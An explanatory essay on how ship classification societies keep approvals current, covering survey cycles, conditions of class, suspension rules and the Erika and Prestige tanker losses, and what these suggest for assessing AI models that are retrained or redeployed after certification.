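# Certifying AI systems that keep changing after approval: lessons from ship classification

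## Why approval goes out of date, and what a ship classification society does

To certify a product, an examiner compares it with a published standard and states in writing that it complies. The statement applies only to that product on that date. This hardly matters for a kettle, because the one in the kitchen stays close to the one that was tested, but it matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI). A developer may retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools a few weeks after the examination, and go on selling it under the same name.

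Shipping has dealt with a related problem since the eighteenth century. A merchant ship works for decades, rusts the whole time, and goes through repairs, conversions and changes of owner. Classification societies keep track of its condition. They are private organisations that publish technical rules for ships, check ships against those rules and list the ones that comply. A ship has "class" when a society accepts that it meets the society's rules. The society's examination of a ship is called a survey, and a surveyor carries it out.

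An approval can go stale in at least four ways. They're worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Wear, or drift, happens gradually and without anyone deciding on it. Salt water thins a ship's steel plates. Even if an AI model that reads hospital scans stays the same, it can lose accuracy as the scanners age and the patients come to differ from those in its training data.

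Deliberate modifications are the easiest changes to anticipate. Someone chooses them and knows when they will happen, so they could report them. For example, a shipowner may have a yard cut a ship in two and weld in a new middle section so that it can carry more cargo. An AI developer may train a model further or replace the filter that screens its answers.

Some AI systems keep learning in service, which a steel hull cannot do. The nearest example on a ship is collision-avoidance software that adjusts itself using the encounters it records at sea. Similarly, some recommendation systems update themselves from each day's clicks. In both cases, the maker approved the learning process but no person approved each resulting change, and it may be hard to tell afterwards what changed.

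Finally, the use or the surroundings can change while the thing itself stays as it was. An operator sends a ferry built for sheltered water across an open ocean. A company takes a model that examiners tested as a chat assistant and lets it send email and spend money. Every weight is the same as before, and the old tests no longer cover what the model can do. (The line between this and drift is blurry for software, since much of what engineers call drift is a slow change in the data a model meets.)

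Most changes are too small to matter. A material change is one large enough that nobody should rely on the earlier assessment without reviewing it, and much of the difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Continuous assurance means keeping the evidence for a system's safety current between assessments, while the system is in use. Both ideas matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. People use them for tasks that no examiner listed in advance. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, if competitors overtake it.

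Ship classification developed to deal with wear and deliberate modification. The marine engineer Fuhrmann (2026), in *Who Rules the Future?*, writes that traditional class rules assumed deterministic systems, meaning steel structures and machinery that surveyors could test against known criteria, whereas AI-driven decisions are probabilistic. That is a real difficulty, but it is separate from learning in service, because a model with frozen weights can give varying answers to the same question, and a system can be deterministic at any given moment while it continues to learn.

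### From the coffee house to "in class"

In the second half of the eighteenth century, marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London needed to know the condition of the ships they were asked to insure. A committee formed in 1760 to provide independent technical assessments, according to *Classification societies*, an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The oldest surviving result of its work is a register book for 1764 to 1766.

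The register graded each ship's hull A, E, I, O or U, with A the best, and its equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. The hull letter reflected both how well the builder had made the ship and how sound it still seemed. The committee tried to reclassify every ship each year, so the people who invented the system already assumed that a grade would go out of date.

According to a University of Oxford case study, the early register gave subscribers not only a ship's grade but also details such as its timber, the dock where it was built, the frequency and quality of its repairs, its cargo depth and its number of guns. Subscriptions brought in money for the surveyors' work, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th Century Register Books* explains, so the merchants and underwriters who relied on the grades helped pay for them. Today's societies get their income from fees for classification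 services, according to the US National Academies. Those fees come largely from the builders and owners whose ships the societies examine, an arrangement that drew scrutiny after the tankers Erika and Prestige broke up.

The symbols changed quickly. By 1768 the register used lower-case a, b and c for hulls and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 for equipment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Classification Symbols*. By 1775 it combined capital letters with numbers, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* dates the first "A1" to that time. A dispute then split the shipping community, and two register books competed from 1800 to 1833, according to University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. The reunited body became an independent classification society in 1834 and published rules for construction and survey the same year.

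Surveyors originally gave each ship a letter grade, which expressed their opinion of its quality. Once societies published rules, surveyors instead checked whether a ship met them, which is a yes-or-no question. This change is probably a large part of why the grades disappeared, though IACS says only that they gave way, "with some exceptions", as the profession evolved. A ship is now either in class or out of it, depending on whether it meets its society's rules.

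A yes-or-no answer leaves out detail, and societies add some of it through notations, which are short codes on the certificate. A service notation states the type of ship or service that the society considered. A navigation notation may limit the ship to coastal or sheltered waters, and in return the society may accept lighter structural parts. A ship is therefore in class for a particular use, which is how classification deals with a change of use. The lighter hull was approved only for calmer water, and a society may suspend the class of a ship whose operator ignores the rules that apply to it.

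Other countries and insurance markets copied the idea. Bureau Veritas started in Antwerp in 1828, the American Bureau of Shipping traces its origins to 1862, Det Norske Veritas dates from 1864 and Japan's ClassNK from 1899. Seven societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in Hamburg on 11 September 1968, according to its own chronology (IACS, 2022). Its members now agree on minimum technical requirements, which each writes into its own rules.

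The information paper lists eleven IACS members as of March 2022, after the Russian register left. IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) lists twelve, including the newly added Türk Loydu, and IIMS's *IACS 2025 Annual Review published* gives the same number for the following year. IACS puts its members' share of world merchant tonnage at over 90%. The fleet figures in the 2024 review work out at about 94% of gross tonnage but only about 78% of ships, so the ships classed outside IACS are mostly small. More than fifty organisations outside IACS also offer some form of classification.

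### Who does what

The owner has overall responsibility for a ship's safety. The owner maintains the ship between surveys, presents it for survey on time, and must promptly tell the society about any damage or defect that may affect its class.

The society's engineers review the design plans before the ship is built. Its surveyors then attend the shipyard, the factories that make the steel and key parts such as the engine, and the sea trials. If all of this goes well, the society issues a certificate of classification, and its surveyors return at set intervals. IACS notes that a surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months and isn't expected to inspect the whole structure on that visit. The surveyor inspects a sample of it, guided by the ship's age and by experience of where corrosion and fatigue tend to appear.

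Classification therefore depends heavily on disclosure by the owner. This is awkward because the owner, who is best placed to know about a cracked frame, also pays for the repair and loses income while the ship is in dock. IACS says that classification works only if builders and owners cooperate with the society openly and in good faith.

The flag administration is the authority of the state where the ship is registered. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires that state to exercise effective control over its ships in technical matters and take the measures needed for safety at sea. International treaties set out what this involves, from stability and fire protection to pollution control, and a ship needs certificates to show that it complies. These legally required certificates are usually called "statutory" certificates, as opposed to class certificates.

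Many flag administrations lack the staff, technical experience or worldwide presence to do all the surveys themselves, so the treaties let them delegate the work to a recognised organisation. This is usually the classification society that already classes the ship. The society then applies its own rules to the ship and also checks the ship against treaty requirements on behalf of a government, to which it answers for that part of the work. A class survey can also serve as the government's survey where its result counts as evidence that the ship meets a statutory requirement.

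Port inspectors work for the countries a ship visits. They can board a foreign ship and detain it over serious deficiencies, so they act as a check on the owner, the flag administration and the society. A regional body of port authorities also rates the recognised organisations, according to the trade site Maritime Page.

Insurers started ship classification, but now they mostly just use it. They read the class record when deciding whether to cover a ship, and a classification society will tell them on request when a ship loses its class.

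### How a private certificate became hard to do without

Classification is formally a service that an owner chooses to buy. IACS says that a vessel built to a society's rules "may apply" for a certificate. But an owner of an ocean-going cargo ship who didn't apply would face problems from two sources.

One source of a classification society's authority is the law, which gives public force to rules that a private body writes and can revise. The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires ships to meet either the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag administration recognises, or national standards that provide an equivalent level of safety. A state can use the second option only if it has such standards. Some states adopt the societies' rules. In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard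 Agency's *MSN 1672 Amendment 4* makes the rules of an authorised society the approved standard for hulls, machinery, electrical installations and control installations. Germany does something similar on points of detail. SOLAS leaves the construction of ladders and walkways in the cargo areas of tankers and bulk carriers "to the satisfaction of the Administration", and guidance from the German flag administration, Deutsche Flagge (2026), tells owners to follow the requirements of one of eight named societies.

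The other is money. An unclassed ship generally can't get finance, insurance, a crew or a charter, according to Maritime Page. Lenders, insurers and charterers don't have to coordinate for this to work, because each wants outside evidence about the ship and the class record is easy to consult.

The two pressures reinforce each other when a ship loses class. The society informs the owner and the flag administration, and publishes the loss of class on its website and in shared databases such as Equasis. The flag administration then generally invalidates the statutory certificates for the ship's construction and equipment. So a decision by a private body, taken under its own rules, can leave a ship without the papers it needs to trade. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the model, because the society cannot itself stop a ship from sailing and relies on governments and businesses that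 have agreed in advance to act on its decisions.

### What the certificate attests

The certificate covers rather little, given how much depends on it. IACS says it attests only that the vessel complies with the rules of the society that issued it. It is not a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness. According to the IACS review, it confirms compliance only "at the time of the survey".

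IACS justifies the disclaimer on the grounds that the society has no control over how the owner crews, operates and maintains the ship between surveys. That is a good reason for not vouching in June for a ship surveyed in January, but it doesn't explain why the society won't vouch for the ship in January, while the surveyor is still on board.

Classification societies do not warrant that a ship is seaworthy, partly because their rules leave out a lot, including the number and qualifications of the crew, how well the ship manoeuvres and, usually, the life-saving appliances. Statutory surveys cover some of these. The surveyor also examines only a sample of what the rules do cover. A ship can therefore be in class, with an honest owner and a competent surveyor, and still be unsafe. Societies presumably have a legal motive too, since a society that warranted seaworthiness would risk a claim after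 every wreck.

An outside examiner of an AI model could use almost the same disclaimer, because the examiner doesn't control the model between assessments either. Corrosion usually takes years to make a sound plate dangerous, while a developer can replace a model in an afternoon. But the developer can also keep an exact copy of the model that the examiner tested, and comparing it with the model now in use will show whether the weights are the same. A surveyor can't make that comparison with a hull. The comparison would detect retraining and any other learning that alters the weights, but not a change of use. It would detect new instructions or tools only if the developer had kept a record of those as well.

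People who rely on class certificates tend to read more into them than the societies promise. The trade outlet PortCalls (2004) wrote that a certificate confirms a ship "is fit for its intended service", which is close to the warranty that IACS disclaims. IACS's own leaflet for the general public, *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), credits the societies with the experience to "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe", although the much more detailed information paper says that they are not guarantors of safety.

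## The five-year survey cycle and conditions of class

A class certificate lasts five years if the ship passes several smaller surveys during that time. IACS members use a common cycle: a survey every year, a more thorough intermediate survey about halfway through, and a renewal survey, often called a special survey, at the end. Surveyors also inspect the outside of the ship's bottom twice in each cycle. All the due dates follow from the certificate's expiry date, whose day and month IACS calls the anniversary date.

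Consider a cargo ship whose certificate runs from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2030.

| Survey | When it can take place | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual | 16 January to 15 July in 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029 | A general external inspection of the hull, machinery and equipment, with some tests; a few hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | Once, between mid-January 2027 and 15 July 2028 | Checks on the structure, with thickness measurements and dry-docking for some ships |
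| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | The underwater hull and related items, in dry dock or afloat |
| Renewal | From the fourth annual survey; complete by 15 April 2030 | Extensive examination of structure, machinery and systems, generally with thickness measurements; up to several weeks |

The six-month window for an annual survey lets the owner choose a convenient port. The renewal survey has no such window after its due date, but the surveyor can start it at the fourth annual survey and spread the work over the last year or so of the certificate.

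The dates of the bottom inspections are less flexible than they appear in the table, because one inspection has to coincide with the renewal survey. If the ship is in dock on the first and last days of its certificate, the inspection in between has to fall between 15 April 2027 and 15 April 2028. Any other date would leave a gap of more than 36 months before or after it.

Statutory surveys follow nearly the same calendar, so one visit can often cover both class and statutory surveys. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out the scheme in its *Survey guidelines under the harmonized system of survey and certification (HSSC), 2011* (2011), which it has since replaced. Those guidelines put the intermediate survey within three months of either the second or the third anniversary. For the example ship, an intermediate survey between mid-July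 2027 and mid-January 2028 would therefore count for class but not for the flag administration. The guidelines also limited a passenger ship's safety certificate to 12 months, compared with five years for cargo ships, presumably because more lives depend on it.

Under the same scheme, annual surveys became mandatory for cargo ships and unscheduled inspections disappeared. An owner therefore has plenty of time to prepare for a surveyor's visit. Port inspectors partly make up for this, since the owner doesn't choose when they board.

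### What surveyors examine and what they sample

A class survey is mostly visual. The surveyor goes over the items listed in the rules, checks selected parts closely and watches some tests. An annual survey aims only to establish that the ship's general condition satisfies the rules. On older ships of certain types the surveyor also enters some specified internal spaces, but on many ships an annual survey could easily miss a crack inside a tank.

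The IMO guidelines gave the annual statutory survey a further purpose, which was to confirm by eye that nobody had made unapproved modifications to the ship or its equipment. A yearly visit can therefore catch some changes that the owner didn't report, as long as they are visible. A new deckhouse is visible in a way that a new version of a control program is not. (Software on classed ships has survey rules of its own, as do autonomous ships.)

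Steel thickness is one of the few things in a hull survey that can be measured against a clear limit. Surveyors measure it with ultrasonic gauges, which time an echo through the plate. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's instructions for domestic vessels, *Ultrasonic Thickness Measurement of Metallic Hulls* (2026), define the corrosion margin as a plate's original thickness minus its minimum allowable thickness. A plate that started at 12 mm and must not fall below 9.6 mm has a margin of 2.4 mm. Once corrosion has used up the margin, the owner must replace the steel.

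Renewal surveys generally include thickness measurements. At intermediate surveys, the measurements required depend on the ship's type and age, and in both cases the surveyor can ask for more. IACS's *Hull Classification Surveys* (2018) has one table of minimum measurements for renewal surveys and another of additional measurements for areas with substantial corrosion. A bad reading therefore leads to more readings nearby, so surveyors don't spread their effort evenly over the hull.

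Surveys become more demanding as a ship ages. Bulk carriers and oil tankers come under an enhanced survey programme, and from the age of 15 they must go into dry dock for the bottom survey between renewals. A younger ship may be able to have that survey afloat. Bureau Veritas' *Rules for the Classification of Naval Ships* (2025) divide the intermediate hull survey of auxiliary vessels into three age bands: 5 to 10 years, 10 to 15, and over 15. Some machinery has its own survey intervals. Surveyors examine boilers twice in five years, and a complete survey of the propeller shaft usually involves drawing it out of the ship.

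A ship that is surveyed late may have moved into an older age band. The revision history in IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) describes a 2013 discussion of a ship that starts its second renewal survey two days after it turns ten. If the surveyor went by the ship's age that day, the more extensive requirements of the third renewal survey would apply. IACS decided that the surveyor should apply the requirements for the ship's age on the original due date. An overdue ship therefore gets the same examination it would have had on time, but it loses its class until the examination is complete.

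### Surveys prompted by an event

A surveyor also attends on other occasions listed by IACS, including damage or suspected damage, repairs, alterations, conversions, port inspections, and changes of owner, name or flag. A surveyor may also attend when there is a request to postpone a survey or a condition of class.

Once the owner has reported damage, a surveyor visits the ship at the earliest opportunity, determines the extent of the damage and decides whether the ship still complies with the rules. The surveyor assesses the ship again after the repair. For statutory certificates, the IMO guidelines similarly required the master or owner to report accidents and any defect that affected the ship's safety. The body that issued the certificate then had to investigate whether an additional survey was necessary.

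An owner who wants to alter the ship in a way that affects its class must ask for a surveyor to attend the work. If the owner goes ahead without one, the society can suspend the ship's class.

This rule probably matters more to AI than the survey schedule does. A conversion, unlike corrosion, is planned, so the society can require that it be surveyed as the work happens, rather than discovering it up to a year later. An examiner could require the same of a developer who plans to retrain a model. But the rule works only if the society can find out about changes, and this would be harder with AI because new weights are easier to hide than a new bulkhead.

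### A patch of corrosion and two outcomes

Suppose that the owner of the example ship, built in 2015, books its intermediate survey for 10 June 2027. In a ballast tank the surveyor finds a small patch of plating that has thinned from 12 mm to 9.4 mm, against a minimum of 9.6 mm. (The ship and the measurements are imaginary.)

What the surveyor does next depends on how serious the defect is:

- A slight dent that doesn't affect the strength of the hull goes into a memorandum, which is a note on the ship's record. Most memoranda have no effect on class. Some do require repeated surveys of a particular space, and IACS accepts that these work as conditions of class in practice.
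- Damage or a temporary repair that the surveyor considers acceptable for a limited time leads to a condition of class. The owner must carry out a repair, survey or other measure by a set date if the ship is to keep its class.
- Extensive wastage beyond the allowable limits, or such wastage combined with damage like buckling or fracture, requires prompt and thorough repair if it affects the strength or watertightness of the hull. The owner doesn't get a deadline to trade towards.
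- If the defects are bad enough, the society can decide that the ship isn't entitled to keep its class even temporarily.

In this case the tank is still watertight and a yard can weld on temporary stiffening. The surveyor accepts this and sets a condition of class requiring the plating to be renewed by 10 December 2027. The plating has lost 2.6 mm in 12 years, so at the same rate it would lose about another 0.1 mm before the deadline. Allowing six months is reasonable because corrosion is slow and a surveyor can estimate its rate. A similar deadline for a fault in an AI model would be much harder to justify, because the fault may do as much harm on the first day as on the hundredth.

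Some societies used to call a condition of class a "recommendation", which sounds optional, although IACS treated both terms as meaning the same requirement. IACS members agreed to use only "condition of class" from 1 July 2020, and "statutory condition" for the equivalent on a statutory certificate. "Recommendation" still appears alongside "condition of class" in IACS's information paper, last updated in 2022, and Bureau Veritas's naval rules of December 2025 have a heading for "surveys and recommendations".

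If the owner renews the plating in November, a surveyor checks the work and clears the condition. The ship stays in class throughout. The owner could also ask for more time, but the society would have to agree before 10 December.

Under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), a ship with an overdue condition of class becomes subject to a suspension procedure, which ends in a decision by the society, rather than automatically losing its class on the due date. Suppose the deadline passes on 10 December and the society decides on 20 December to suspend class. Some societies would date the suspension from 20 December and others from 10 December. Between those dates, the society generally can't confirm to a charterer that the ship is in class.

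The owner can still recover the ship's class by making the repair. If a surveyor verifies the new plating in March 2028, the society reinstates class from then on, but the ship remains "disclassed" for the period from suspension to reinstatement. That could matter if, for instance, an insurance claim arose from an accident in January.

If the suspension lasts six months, the society withdraws the ship's class, which for this ship would happen in June 2028. A suspension can last longer while a ship isn't trading, for example because it is laid up or a surveyor is attending it for reinstatement. After withdrawal, the owner has to put the ship through a survey for admission to class, rather than just finish the one overdue repair.

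### Automatic suspension and suspension by decision

Class is suspended automatically when a periodic survey is overdue, whatever condition the ship is in. For the example ship, this happens if the 2026 annual survey isn't complete by 15 July, the intermediate survey by 15 July 2028, or the renewal survey by 15 April 2030. The class certificate includes a warning to the owner about the deadlines for annual and intermediate surveys, or refers to the rule that contains them.

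Other grounds for suspension require the society to decide. They include leaving a condition of class unmet, operating the ship outside the rules, loading it too deep, failing to request a survey after finding damage, and carrying out repairs or alterations without a surveyor.

The difference seems sensible. Anyone with access to the record can tell whether a survey took place by a certain date, but deciding whether an alteration affected class takes technical judgement, and the society has to learn about the alteration first. Automatic suspension also spares surveyors from arguing with a paying client about whether a missed survey matters. It is somewhat rigid, because a sound ship that misses a survey loses class just as a dangerous one does.

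IACS allows several exceptions to the suspension rule. Suspension doesn't take effect if a surveyor is already attending the ship to finish the survey before it returns to trade. IACS clarified this exception in the procedure in 2015, after external auditors had faulted some societies for not suspending ships that were in port or in a shipyard and partway through the survey.

For a renewal survey, the society can also grant up to three months more in exceptional circumstances, such as a lack of dry docks or spare parts. A surveyor must first attend the ship, carry out an annual survey, re-examine any conditions of class and complete as much of the renewal survey as practicable. If the ship was also due for dry-docking, an approved diving company usually has to inspect it underwater. A ship at sea when its certificate expires may get an extension as far as its next port, if the society agrees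 beforehand.

A late survey doesn't move the next deadline. If the example ship gets an extension and completes its renewal survey on 10 July 2030, its new certificate still expires on 15 April 2035. Without this rule, an owner who obtained a three-month extension every time would gain a year over four cycles.

The rules allow for events beyond anyone's control, including war, strikes, severe weather and government restrictions that keep surveyors away from a ship. During the Covid-19 pandemic, IACS temporarily let societies grant up to three more months, case by case and with the flag administration's agreement, according to Bureau Veritas' *IACS* (2020). The survey system depends on a qualified person being able to reach the ship, which could not be assumed for much of 2020.

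The current version of the suspension procedure took effect on 1 January 2026. It changed only the wording about which societies the procedure covers, so the deadlines above still apply. The procedure applies to ships of more than 100 gross tonnage, but a society may exempt some types, such as fishing vessels and military ships, if it has its own arrangements for them.

### Who is told, and the statutory certificates

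The society must notify the owner and the flag administration in writing whenever it suspends, withdraws or reinstates class. When two societies class the same ship under an agreement to share the work, one that suspends class for technical reasons must tell the other within five working days. The second society must then suspend class too, unless it can document that the suspension is incorrect, so an owner can't easily fall back on the more lenient of the two.

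For a ship under SOLAS, the letter must also state that certain statutory certificates are "implicitly invalidated" by the loss of class. The word "implicitly" leaves it slightly unclear whether the certificates lapse automatically or the flag administration still has to act. The legal reasoning is that most ships meet the SOLAS construction requirements through class, so a ship that loses class has usually lost the basis for its construction certificate as well.

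How statutory certificates are suspended still depends on the flag administration. The Croatian Register of Shipping's *Possible statuses of the vessel by the classification* describes much the same suspension procedure for statutory certificates as for class, except that the Register must agree each step with the flag administration in advance, either through a general arrangement or case by case.

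### How long a defect can go unseen

If defects arise evenly over time and every survey finds all of them, a defect goes unseen for half the interval between surveys on average, and for the whole interval at most. When surveys are exactly a year apart, that is six months on average and 12 at most. For a part that surveyors open only at the five-year renewal, it is 30 months on average and 60 at most.

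The survey windows can add six months to the longest possible wait between annual surveys. An owner could present the example ship on 16 January 2026, 15 July 2027 and 16 January 2028, leaving gaps of 18 months and 6 months. More defects arise during the long gap, and they also wait longer to be found. The average wait is the sum of the squares of the gaps divided by twice their sum. Here that is (18² + 6²) / (2 × 24), or 7.5 months, compared with 6 months for equal gaps. For bottom inspections, gaps of 36 and 24 months give an average of 15.6 months, compared with 15 for equal gaps. Flexible dates therefore add little to the average wait.

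Sampling is a bigger problem. If surveys are independent and each has only a probability p of finding a given defect, the average wait before it is found rises to T(1/p − 1/2), where T is the interval between surveys. With annual surveys and a one-in-two chance, the average is 18 months, and the wait no longer has a maximum. This estimate is optimistic if surveyors tend to check the same places every year, because they may then have almost no chance of finding a crack elsewhere until a more thorough survey.

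The time allowed for repair adds to the time the defect goes undetected. At its average rate of corrosion, the plating in the example fell below its minimum thickness about 11 months before the surveyor measured it. The condition of class allows six more months for repair, so the ship could trade for about 17 months with plating below the limit, and the society would know about the defect for only the last six.

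It is reasonable to assume that corrosion defects appear evenly over time, but deliberate changes may not. A developer who updates a model every month makes about 12 changes between annual assessments. A major update released the day after an assessment goes unexamined for almost a year, and a developer who finds assessments inconvenient has some reason to time releases that way. More frequent assessments reduce the wait only in proportion, so an examiner would have to return every two weeks to bring the average wait down to one week. Reviewing material changes before release removes the wait for those changes, and examiners can then use periodic assessments to look for drift and anything the review missed.

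### Alternatives to one large inspection

Most modern ships carry more than 300 pieces of machinery, according to Bureau Veritas' *Finding the right machinery maintenance system for ship owners*. Under the normal system, a surveyor examines all of them during the renewal survey. This concentrates a lot of work in a period when the ship may be earning nothing. Owners can choose among several alternatives.

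A continuous survey spreads the work over five years. If an owner divides 300 items evenly, about 60 come up each year. The chief engineer examines each item first, and a surveyor follows with a confirmatory survey. Each item still has a five-year interval, so a defect in any one pump still goes unexamined for 30 months on average. Safety benefits less directly, because the society gets new evidence about part of the machinery every year and a fault in one pump may prompt someone to check others of the same type. If an item is overdue at the annual survey, the ship's class can be suspended unless the society agrees to postpone the item's examination.

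Planned maintenance gives each item its own schedule, based on the manufacturer's advice or on running hours. On a running-hours schedule, a generator that runs constantly is due for maintenance sooner than a standby unit of the same age. The classification society approves the owner's maintenance software, carries out an initial survey of the system, and periodically audits the system and its records.

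Condition monitoring replaces part of that schedule with measurements from fixed sensors, portable instruments or samples. In the simpler form, the crew acts when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Predictive maintenance uses past and present data to estimate when a part will fail, possibly with machine learning. The interval T shrinks to almost nothing for faults the sensors can detect, such as a bearing that vibrates more as it wears, but stays the same for other faults. Similarly, a developer who continuously logs a deployed model's outputs would shorten the interval only for the kinds of failure that someone has thought to look for.

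These alternatives give the owner's staff more of the work. The chief engineer who opens the pump works for the owner, and the surveyor increasingly checks records and procedures instead of machinery. Bureau Veritas's naval rules therefore require an annual audit of planned maintenance, limit which surveys the chief engineer may carry out, and allow the chief engineer's authorisation to be suspended. An outside auditor of an AI company would face a similar choice between testing the model and checking how well the company tests it. Checking the company's testing is cheaper and can happen more often, but it depends much more on the company keeping honest records.

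In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to allow remote inspection techniques for close-up hull surveys of existing bulk carriers and oil tankers, under amendments that enter into force on 1 January 2028. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) defines these techniques as ways of surveying a structure without direct physical access by the attending surveyor. A typical example is using a drone to film the top of a cargo hold. IACS's general hull survey requirements already had a section on remote inspection techniques in 2018.

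The surveyor still has to be on board. The *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, explains that the standard remains a traditional close-up survey, in which the surveyor is normally within arm's reach of the steel. A remote technique has to provide an equivalent level of inspection. The accompanying non-mandatory guidelines call for certified firms, live video and confirmatory surveys, and keep the traditional method for some cases.

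In a remote survey, the surveyor isn't on the ship. IACS adopted a requirement on remote classification surveys in March 2022. The IMO committee approved guidance on remote statutory surveys at its May 2026 meeting, but IMO has yet to develop the planned codes that will show which survey items are eligible.

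## Erika and Prestige: two classed tankers that broke up

The tankers Erika and Prestige both broke in two, the Erika off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and the Prestige off north-west Spain on 19 November 2002. Both were old single-hulled ships carrying heavy fuel oil. Both were classed by members of IACS, the Erika by the Italian society RINA and the Prestige by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). Investigators broadly agree on why the Erika failed, but they never settled the cause of the Prestige's first hull failure, so the Prestige case is weaker evidence about surveys.

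### The Erika

The fullest account is the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, the French commission of enquiry into accidents at sea. The ship was 24 years old when it sank and had sailed under eight names and three flags. Four classification societies had classed it in turn: Japan's ClassNK, ABS from 1980, Bureau Veritas from 1993 and RINA from June 1998.

Between 1990 and 1998, successive owners converted some of the Erika's cargo tanks to carry seawater ballast. This made the ship wear out faster, because heavy oil protects steel, whereas alternating seawater and salty air corrodes it. Heated cargo in adjacent tanks made the corrosion worse by causing condensation. The two No. 2 ballast tanks, one on each side of the ship, had almost no protective coating left.

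Several people noticed the corrosion, as CPEM's record of the main examinations shows.

| Date | Who examined the ship | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas, Ravenna | No. 2 ballast tanks unacceptable; steel up to 19% thinner than when built |
| December 1997 | Port inspectors, Rotterdam | Ship detained for 24 hours; deficiencies included a corroded bulkhead in the accommodation |
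| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | Deck plating 18% to 68% thinner; ship unacceptable without major repairs |
| May 1998 | Port inspectors, Stavanger | Eleven deficiencies, one of them hull corrosion; no detention |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, renewal survey at Bijela, Montenegro | About 100 tonnes of steel replaced; ship accepted into class |
| May 1999 | Port inspectors, Porto Torres | Certificates checked; no deficiencies |
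| November 1999 | RINA, annual survey at Augusta, Sicily | Thinned deck stiffeners in the No. 2 tanks; measurements and repairs due by the end of January 2000 |

The last entry is what IACS now calls a condition of class. The surveyor saw that the steel had thinned, didn't measure it, and gave the owner about two months to have it measured. A measuring firm apparently came aboard at the next port but postponed the work because it lacked some equipment. The ship broke up 18 days after the survey, with seven weeks of the deadline left. CPEM remarked that an annual survey doesn't normally lead to such demands, which made them more worrying. (The survey also ended nine days after its window had closed. CPEM does not record a suspension.)

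On 11 December the Erika was crossing the Bay of Biscay in a gale when it began to list. In CPEM's reconstruction, a crack had opened in the bulkhead between a full cargo tank and the nearly empty No. 2 starboard ballast tank, and oil was pouring through. The damaged bulkhead no longer supported the frames inside the ballast tank, so they buckled and the ship's side cracked. Early the next morning part of the side tore away, and about two hours later the hull broke. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew. About 20,000 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted 400 km of coast, according to Aquarium La Rochelle's *20 years ago*.

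CPEM blamed the loss of the *Erika* on insufficient maintenance and the rapid corrosion that followed, and considered every other factor secondary. Malta, the flag state, also found corrosion to be a significant factor, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika* reported. Experts appointed by the French courts called the loss the inevitable consequence of corrosion in the No. 2 tanks, according to ITIC's *Erika*.

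RINA disputed this emphasis. In a preliminary report, summarised in MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, it placed the first crack low in the hull and argued that people had misjudged and mishandled it for 18 hours. CPEM criticised the master and the ship's manager for failing to alert the French authorities promptly, but it calculated that the ship's course and speed had not been decisive and that the crew's transfers of liquid between tanks had reduced the strain on the hull.

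### The Prestige

The Prestige was 26 years old and carried 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil. It appears to have been classed by ABS since it was built, so a change of classification society doesn't explain its loss. It had its last renewal survey in China in 2001, along with extensive steel repairs, and its last annual survey in Dubai in May 2002. It then spent 131 days moored at St Petersburg as a floating oil store, with barges and tankers coming alongside.

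According to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004), a large wave struck the ship on 13 November and the crew heard a loud bang. The ship listed about 10 degrees within two minutes, which implies a hole of roughly 6 to 12 square metres. The side of an empty ballast tank had probably given way, followed by the bulkhead between it and the empty tank in front. The cargo wasn't badly loaded, since the calculated forces on the hull at departure were at most 62% of the permitted values.

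The investigators named four possible weaknesses: damage from ships coming alongside at St Petersburg, metal fatigue, stresses from joining a lot of new steel to old, and corrosion. They thought that two or more of these had probably combined.

According to MarineLink, ABS favoured the explanation that the Prestige had been damaged at St Petersburg, though it conceded that there was no evidence of this. It pointed to similar damage on a sister ship in 1989. The explanation suited ABS because it placed the cause after the last survey, but the Bahamian investigators couldn't rule it out. They noted, however, that nobody had reported such damage despite constant activity around the ship.

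The location of the failure also leaves its cause uncertain. The bulkhead between the two flooded tanks stood at frame 71. According to The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster*, the Chinese yard had made extensive repairs near that frame, and a large fender for ships coming alongside had hung there too. Poor repairs and contact damage would both have weakened the same part of the hull.

The ship stayed afloat for six days. Its master and the salvors asked to bring it into shelter, but the Spanish authorities refused and ordered it away from the coast. The salvage master believed shelter was the only way to save the ship and its cargo. The hull kept deteriorating under tow until it broke. An estimated 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped, and Spain's claims on the international compensation fund reached €579 million, according to IOPC Funds. A survey that caught the original weakness might have prevented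 all of this, but the decision to tow the ship out to sea may also have made the spill much larger.

### Why the surveys did not prevent the loss of the Erika

Sampling was part of the problem. The measuring firm took about 7,000 thickness readings in 1998, around 250 of them on the main deck. CPEM considered this too few for a ship of that size. Its figures put the deck area at over 3,000 square metres, or about 13 square metres per reading. CPEM thought the most dangerous corrosion was in deep, isolated spots of a few square centimetres. A random reading would almost never hit a given spot that small, and even 10 times as many readings would have missed most of them.

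The strength calculation for the whole hull also did not show that one bulkhead was close to failing. After the repairs, the hull's calculated resistance to bending was still 3% to 5% above the IACS minimum for a ship in service. CPEM concluded that the ship could have withstood the storm if every part of the structure had been intact and properly connected.

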